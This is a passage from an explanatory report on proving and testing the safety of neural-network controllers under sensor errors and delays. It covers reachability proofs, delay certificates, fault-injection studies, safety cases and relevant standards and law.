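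Standard Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis assumes that the controller has the true state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) adapts it for a fixed controller that acts on x + e, where x is the true state and e is a measurement error that stays within a given box. The analysis treats this error as one more disturbance. If the controller is a neural network, a separate tool first calculates the range of commands it could give at each grid point for all permitted errors, and the analysis assumes the worst command in that range. The proof remains valid but becomes more conservative.

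The first example is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres a second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centre line for 20 seconds. A network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images, and a short formula turns these estimates into steering. The proof replaces the image network with a limit on its error, taken from a set of simulated test images. On a grid of about a million points, each calculation took no more than two seconds on a graphics processor.

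The aircraft was provably safe with a limit that covered 99.68% of the test errors. With a slightly larger limit, covering 99.7%, the original controller was no longer safe, although Lin and colleagues found other settings of the steering formula that were. At ten images a second, a 20-second run uses 200 images. If their errors were independent and distributed as in the test set, all 200 would stay within the smaller limit in only about 53% of runs. The proof wouldn't apply to the other runs, though the aircraft might well be safe in them.

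The second example is a lunar rover whose position estimate gets worse in the dark, by up to 0.1 metres in each direction for every second since it last switched on its headlights. The result shows how long the rover can drive in the dark from each state before it has to use its lights. The analysis used 100 million grid points. Calculating the network's command ranges took about 30 minutes, and the rest of the analysis took 20 seconds. The same reasoning gives a recalibration deadline for a drifting sensor. If the tank's thermometer drifts by at most 0.1 degrees an hour and the water must stay below 65 °C, the deadline is slightly under 50 hours for a perfect controller.

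In a simpler rover test using a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, Lin and colleagues compared their grid method with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that computes sets of possible states from one time step to the next. The unsafe regions NNV 2.0 computed were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's, and the ratio grew over longer periods as overestimates accumulated. NNV 2.0 took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the grid method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor.

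The size of the grid is also the method's main limit. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion. The study did not model delay. Each sample of delay would add past states or commands to the grid as extra variables, so a delay of ten samples would make the method infeasible even for the single-variable tank.

### Certificates that hold for every delay

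A certificate is a set of conditions on the equations that, if met, guarantee a property without anyone having to calculate the plant's motion step by step. In *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (Montazeri and Siami, 2025), the conditions guarantee that deviations die out for every constant delay, however long.

It may seem impossible that any delay is harmless, since delay ruined the integrator. Consider a different plant, whose deviation follows

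rate of change of x = −2·x(t) + 3·x(t−τ)

The first term could be heat loss to the room, and the second could be warm water that returns through a long pipe after a time τ. Without control, deviations grow. A network that receives the same late value, x(t−τ), adds a correction of between −3 and −2 times that value, so the combined late term is between 0 and 1 times x(t−τ). If x is positive and has just reached M, its highest value in the last τ minutes, the first term contributes −2M and the combined late term at most +M, so x has to fall for any τ.

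The certificate for several variables follows the same pattern:

1. The network's output lies between two fixed multiples of its input, over a stated range.
2. With the lower multiple, the late terms are never negative, so deviations that start positive stay positive.
3. With the upper multiple and no delay, the loop is stable.

If these conditions hold, the loop is stable for every constant delay. Checking the first takes one pass through the network, and the others are quick matrix checks. On an example with three states, the test took about 0.00005 seconds. An established method, which has to solve a large optimisation problem again for each delay, was up to 100,000 times slower and couldn't certify one of the two settings tested. Montazeri and Siami trained their network to imitate a PID controller but do not report its size. Their simulations of the loop, with delays of up to 16 seconds,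 agreed with the certificate.

The second condition is very restrictive because it allows a network to cancel a late effect that makes the plant's state grow, but never to overcorrect it. The tank's integrator fails the condition because its only late term is a negative correction. The certificate also fails for some loops that are stable for every delay. In the pipe example, a network with a gain of −4 leaves a late term of −1. The heat loss still outweighs this term, so the loop is stable, but the condition fails because the term is negative.

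The result is also weaker than a safety requirement, because it guarantees only that deviations eventually vanish, possibly more slowly with a longer delay. It covers only starting histories in which every variable is positive or zero, and it assumes accurate measurements and a constant delay. It does allow for uncertainty in the plant's coefficients, but an engineer whose system has jitter and a biased sensor would still need one of the other methods.

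### Proofs for controllers that use a camera

When the controller's input is an image, a proof needs a description of which images can occur in each state. But no equation gives the exact picture of a road from 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre. The taxiing study avoided needing such a description by bounding the error of the position estimate. That isn't possible when one network turns images directly into steering, because there is no separate position estimate.

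Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, trained a second network to generate the images. Its inputs are the car's state s and ten numbers z, each between −1 and 1, which represent everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and road texture. For simulated driving and taxiing, they trained it on 20,000 images labelled with the state. The proof treats the generator, the controller and the car's equations as one system and covers all values of z.

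This applies to real images only under the assumption that, for every state and every real environment, some z gives a generated image within a small distance ε of the real one. A finite set of photographs can support this assumption but can't prove it. If no training image was taken through a muddy lens, there is little reason to expect the generator to produce such an image for any z.

Covering all starting states as well would take too much computing, so they combine the proof with a statistical bound. They draw N starting states at random and try to prove safety from each. With a chance of at most δ of being wrong,

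share of all starting states that are safe ≥ share proved − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

The sample contained 2,000 starting states. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is 0.03, so if the tool proved all 2,000 safe, at least 97% of all starting states would be safe. If it proved 1,900 safe, at least 92% would be. Applying the formula doesn't require knowing how starting states are distributed, but the sample must come from the same distribution as the states encountered in use, so a sample from dry, well-marked roads gives no guarantee for a car that usually starts on worn roads.

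Ma and colleagues also made the controllers easier to verify by penalising fast growth of the calculated sets during training and gradually lengthening the period over which safety had to be proved. In two simulators and for a small F1Tenth racing car in a model city, this guaranteed safety from a larger share of starting states than three other training methods did. The images were greyscale and only 8 by 16 pixels. A two-megapixel camera produces over 15,000 times as many pixels, and the researchers leave higher resolutions to later work.

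### What happened to a verified racing car

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier test of such a proof on a real vehicle. Small neural networks steered a one-tenth-scale racing car along a corridor and round a right-angled turn, using only lidar. The car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres a second. The requirement was that the car never come within 0.3 metres of a wall for seven seconds, from any starting position in a range 20 centimetres wide.

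The team trained twelve networks with 21 lidar rays as input and two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. Their tool, Verisig, used Taylor models to track the set of positions the car could be in. To keep these sets small, it divided the starting range into slices of 0.5 centimetres or less. It verified ten of the twelve networks. The slowest network to verify took an average of 6.4 hours per slice. Only about a tenth of the computing time was spent on the network, and the rest was spent on the car's motion and the lidar model. A ray near a corner can hit either of two walls, and each possibility needs its own calculation. The tool could handle most slices with 41 rays but failed with 61, while the real lidar has 1,081.

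Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each network, in a corridor with the same dimensions. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs were safe, but only 72 were safe in the unmodified corridor. One of the verified networks crashed in all ten of its runs there.

The crashes are consistent with the proof because its model assumes that the car's position and the walls determine the length of every lidar ray. In the real corridor, some rays bounced off shiny surfaces and never returned, so the lidar indicated open space where there was a wall. When the team removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, the same networks crashed in simulation too. For the four networks shown, between 24% and 83% of runs were safe. The team couldn't eliminate all reflections in the covered corridor, so lidar faults caused the remaining crashes there as well.

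The experiment doesn't show that the verified networks were safer than the unverified ones, although the team concludes that the verification result correlated strongly with safe driving when the environment matched the model. In the covered corridor, the ten networks that Verisig verified were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two it couldn't verify were safe in 19 of 20. The two groups needn't differ, because failure to verify a network isn't evidence that it is unsafe. In the unmodified corridor, the training algorithm seems to have mattered more. Networks trained with TD3 were safe in 50 of 60 runs, against 22 of 60 for those trained with its predecessor, DDPG.

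Accounting for missing rays in the proof would have been hard. Five of the 21 rays can disappear in 20,349 combinations, and the car takes about 70 scans in seven seconds. Treating each ray as uncertain over its full 5-metre range would avoid checking each combination, but the calculated sets would probably fill the corridor. The team also failed to train a network that coped with missing rays, despite adding measurement noise in training. Losing a ray changes its reading by metres, far more than ordinary noise does.

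### When a fault exceeds its bound

A proof of this kind shows that the requirement holds if the errors and delays stay within given limits. Once a fault exceeds a limit, the proof no longer shows whether the system is safe. For the tank, the bound on the deviation grows in proportion to the error because the loop is linear. But a network can respond moderately to errors up to 0.2 degrees and sharply to an error of 0.3 degrees.

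Engineers can find out how much sensor error a safety proof tolerates by repeating the calculation with larger and larger errors, as in the taxiing study, until the proof fails. The designer has a margin if the proof fails only at errors far larger than any the sensor has produced. The original claim of safety is fragile when errors just above that level are enough, as with the aircraft.

They can also prove that the system recovers from a brief fault. With current readings, a single reading that is 3 degrees wrong can push the tank up to 1.6 degrees off target, which breaks the requirement. But by the same equation, once errors are back within 0.2 degrees, any deviation of up to 2 degrees is guaranteed to shrink to less than 0.5 within three minutes. This proof doesn't cover a sensor that stays wrong.

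Engineers can use time stamps and monitors to check some of the limits on error and delay while the plant runs. If a monitor reliably detects sensor errors above 3 degrees within a minute, they can try to prove that the plant stays safe during that minute whatever the error, and that the fallback can take over safely, without the failed sensor, from every state the plant might be in by then.

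## Testing with injected faults and building the safety case

A proof covers only errors and delays within the limits set in its assumptions, and many controllers are too large for anyone to prove much about them. In both cases, engineers can run the controller on deliberately corrupted or delayed data and measure what happens to the plant.

### From a hazard to a list of tests

A fault-injection campaign starts with a hazard analysis, which lists harmful events and their possible causes. Suppose water more than 5 degrees above its target could scald someone. The tank can get that hot if the thermometer reads low, gets stuck on a reading while the water is cold, or sends readings late, or if a command to reduce the heating gets lost. Each of these causes becomes a fault to inject. A thermometer that reads high can lead to a different hazard, water that is too cold.

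Each fault then needs a size, an onset and a duration. The tests have to run in a closed loop, because the damage often comes from the controller's response to the fault. The score for each run is its highest temperature, compared with the 5-degree limit.

The table uses the idealised tank from the delay examples, which loses no heat. The controller removes 0.8 of the measured deviation each minute, and the results follow from that rule.

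| Injected fault | State at onset | Duration | Highest temperature above target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 3 °C low | On target | Lasting | 3.0 °C | Pass |
| Readings one minute late | Cold water has just lowered the tank by 3 °C | Lasting | 2.3 °C | Pass |
| Reading 3 °C low and one minute late | On target | Lasting | 5.3 °C | Fail |
| Stuck reading | On target | 10 minutes | 0 °C | Pass |
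| Stuck reading | 2 °C too cold | 3 minutes | 2.8 °C | Pass |
| Stuck reading | 2 °C too cold | 10 minutes | 14 °C | Fail |
| Drift of −0.1 °C an hour | On target | 24 hours | 2.4 °C | Pass |
| Drift of −0.1 °C an hour | On target | 60 hours | 6.0 °C | Fail |

The controller passes with either the sensor bias or the delay alone, but fails when both are present. The bias makes it heat the water 3 degrees too warm, and the late readings make it overshoot by another 2.3 degrees. The stuck thermometer can be harmless or dangerous, depending on when it sticks. With the drifting thermometer, the controller would pass every test that lasted only one day.

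Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical. Five types of fault, each with four sizes, three onsets and three durations, give 180 tests with one fault, 12,960 with two faults of different types and 466,560 with three.

### Random runs, searches and real hardware

In random sampling, software draws faults from a chosen distribution, ideally one that reflects how often each fault occurs in use. The share of failed runs then estimates how often the controller fails under those faults. But dangerous combinations of faults may be so rare that thousands of runs contain none.

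A search looks for the worst case instead. It scores each run by its margin, here 5 degrees minus the highest deviation, and uses past scores to choose the next test. With readings one minute late, a bias of 2 degrees leaves a margin of 1.5 degrees and a bias of 2.5 degrees leaves 0.6, so the search tries larger biases and finds failures above about 2.84 degrees. Both of those first runs pass, so pass/fail results alone wouldn't have shown which biases to try next. The share of failures in a search doesn't estimate a failure rate, because the tests are chosen to produce failures, and finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

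Both methods usually run in simulation, which may leave out the real computer's delays and the software that handles missing data. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller runs on its own hardware and receives sensor signals in real time from a simulated plant. Engineers can unplug a cable, overload the network or corrupt a signal.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, covers AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. It recommends that operators start with simple, quick tests on separate infrastructure, move to realistic systems that include hardware in the loop, and only then test in production.

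Tests on real hardware run in real time, which limits how many can be done. On one test rig, 3,000 ten-minute runs take three weeks, while 3,000 runs of the 60-hour drift test would take over 20 years. Slow faults therefore need to be tested in simulation, with a few hardware runs to check that the simulator behaves like the real system.

### How much a clean record supports

If a controller fails in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

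(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. After only 60 such runs, it is about 5%. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

The Clopper–Pearson method gives the exact limit for any number of failures. Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) use it in *ScenicProver* to turn simulated tests into guarantees about automated vehicles. They point out that the result holds only for the simulated system.

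Tests can easily fail to be independent. Replaying one recorded fault 3,000 times mostly repeats one test, and so does cutting a long drive into 3,000 short pieces. Engineers who adjust the controller until it passes a set of tests need a fresh set to measure its failure rate.

The limit also applies only to the mix of faults tested. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 clean runs contained slow drift. The limit for drift alone is then about 10%. If half the faults in the real plant are drift, the 3,000 runs no longer support a figure near one in a thousand.

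Fault injection still achieves far more than waiting for faults to happen. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, has four safety integrity levels, the third of which requires a continuously operating function to have fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. By the same formula, showing this through normal operation would take 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years. But if dangerous sensor faults occur once in 10,000 hours and the controller mishandles at most one in a thousand of them, they cause at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The 3,000 runs support only the mishandling rate. The fault rate has to come from maintenance records, and failures that happen without any fault need separate evidence.

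### Errors injected at a junction

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a large fault-injection campaign on a simulated car. The car starts 250 metres from a junction without traffic lights and has to cross between five cars that have right of way. The researchers altered the vehicle positions that the perception software passes to the controller, not the sensor data. One test therefore covers different faults that have the same effect, such as a dirty lens and a software error that hide the same car.

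The experiment used six types of error with 20 settings in total, and tested each setting at five probabilities between 1% and 50%. In half of the conditions, the software decided at random in every control cycle whether to inject the error, so the error came and went. In the other half, it decided once at the start, and the error either lasted for the whole run or didn't occur at all. There were 200 conditions with about 50 runs each. The experiment produced 9,661 valid runs with injection switched on and 8,695 with it off.

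About 1% of the runs without injection ended in a collision. The table compares the odds of a collision (runs with one divided by runs without) with this baseline, and gives the reduction in the average smallest distance to another car, which was 8.62 metres in the baseline:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline | Reduction in smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| A real car goes missing | 5.2 | 1.42 m |
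| A sector of the view goes blank | 4.9 | 1.85 m |
| The whole view rotates | 2.5 | 1.72 m |
| A car appears that isn't there | 2.2 | 1.60 m |
| The data arrive late | 1.8 | 1.11 m |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.52 m |

These averages combine very different results. A delay of 0.29 seconds did not significantly change the odds of a collision, while 0.58 seconds tripled them. Rotating the view 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. Collisions were rarer than in the baseline when the missing or invented car was third in line. Testing only one delay or one direction could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about the same type of error.

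The distance figures are doubtful. Errors that lasted a whole run had an average probability of 18%, so about 82% of those runs contained no error. Even if every run with an error had reduced the distance to zero, the average would have fallen by only 1.57 metres, but the reported reduction for lasting errors is 1.73 metres. Something else must have differed between the runs with and without injection switched on. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the errors actually occurred.

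The collision figures look more reliable, because error probabilities of 1% and 5% left the odds of a collision close to the baseline, but they probably understate how dangerous an error is when it occurs. Lasting errors raised the odds of a collision by a factor of 3.9 on average. If runs without an error crashed as rarely as the baseline runs, roughly 15% to 20% of the runs with an error must have crashed.

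The campaign tested a fixed rule that looks for gaps in traffic, at only one junction. Its method could be used to test a learned controller, but its results provide no evidence about one. None of the process or energy studies described earlier varied the type, size, probability and duration of faults together on this scale. Saad Saoud's ventilation simulation comes closest, but it too tested a fixed rule.

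### Contracts between components

Neither proofs nor tests cover everything, so engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. Contracts connect the parts of the argument by stating what each component guarantees under certain assumptions.

*Analysing Ultra-Wide Band Positioning for Geofencing in a Safety Assurance Context* (2022) gives the example of a pressure sensor in a factory. The sensor's contract covers its accuracy, including its poorer performance at very low temperatures. Tests and records of the sensor in use provide the evidence. The engineer who assembles the system can then check whether that accuracy is enough.

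The tank's controller could have a contract too. If the readings are either all current or all one minute late, and the thermometer has a constant error of at most 2.8 degrees, the water stays within 5 degrees of its target after the error appears. The word "constant" matters, because an error that swings in time with the loop could do much more harm. A safety case for the tank might then contain these claims:

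| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The thermometer's error stays below 2.8 °C | Daily calibration and drift records | Drift faster than 0.1 °C an hour |
| Readings are at most one minute late | A monitor that checks time stamps | A wrong clock |
| Within these limits, the water stays within 5 °C of its target | A calculation or formal proof | A tank that behaves differently from the model |
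| Outside them, the monitor and fallback keep the water below the limit | Runs with injected faults | Real faults unlike those in the tests |

Research papers often leave out the bounds on noise, missing data and latency that their guarantees depend on. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) asks researchers to state these bounds and to show how their results change as the bounds are loosened or tightened.

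### A safety case for emergency braking

Vin and colleagues built a safety case for a simulated car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. The simulated car measures this distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The radar's contract guarantees a limit on its error if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's contract does the same if there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no guarantee.

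When both contracts apply, the median is also within the limit, however wrong the camera is, because the median cannot fall outside the range of the two accurate readings. Suppose the true distance is 40 metres and the limit is 1 metre. If the radar gives 40.6, the laser 39.5 and the camera 55, the median is 40.6. If the camera gives 10 instead, the median is 39.5.

This argument covered 35% of the simulated conditions, so the team needed to test only the rest. They also proved that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance, after allowing for the permitted error, is too short. They assumed at least a 99% probability that the brakes slow the car as specified.

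The software combines such claims by assuming the worst case, in which the parts never fail in the same run. If one part works in at least 96% of runs and another in at least 99%, both work in at least 96 + 99 − 100 = 95%. The confidence levels multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence give a combined result at 99.8%.

After eight hours of testing, the combined argument guaranteed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.6% of runs, compared with 91.6% from testing the whole system without contracts. The combined argument had already reached 93.3% after 15 minutes. Contracts also save work later, because engineers who retrain the camera network would have to repeat only the tests that depend on it.

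A guarantee of 94.6% is far too weak for a real car, because it allows about one run in 18 to fail. The sensors were also simple models that add errors to the true distance. In a real car, the laser's contract helps only if its maker's claims about clear air are correct.

### Standards and legal duties

Standards for this kind of evidence are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. IEC 61508 gives no method for showing that a trained network is safe, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults above the lowest safety integrity level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, describes ways to use AI in a safety function or to protect AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

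For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian in glare. Hazards from broken parts fall under ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. According to ISO (2024), it covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI parts of mass-produced vehicles, and describes properties that can support a safety case. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

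The voluntary joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises operators to check AI outputs against other sensors, test for latency, watch for declining accuracy and set thresholds for returning to conventional control. It also recommends limiting direct control by AI without a person in the loop, and says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A person might not have noticed the drifting humidity sensor in the simulated kiln, so checking against other sensors seems more useful for that fault.

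Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this. The Act also requires developers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, but lets developers choose the threshold values.

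| Text | Faulty sensors | Timing | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding) | Resilience to errors and faults | No specific limit | Resilience to inconsistencies in the surroundings |
| IEC 61508 (voluntary) | Limits on dangerous hardware failures | Detection and response before the hazard can develop | No method for trained networks |
| ISO 21448 (voluntary) | Left to ISO 26262 | Late detection counts as a performance limit | The main subject |
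| ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Random hardware errors in AI parts | Not a separate item in its scope | Inadequate outputs |
| Joint guidance (voluntary) | Checks against other sensors | Latency tests | Monitoring and a return to conventional control |

The Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic management or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A scheduler that only lowers a building's electricity bill would probably fall outside it. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars either, because the Act leaves them to the EU's vehicle approval rules. The EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

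An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 also gave operators more time by postponing the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as energy supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
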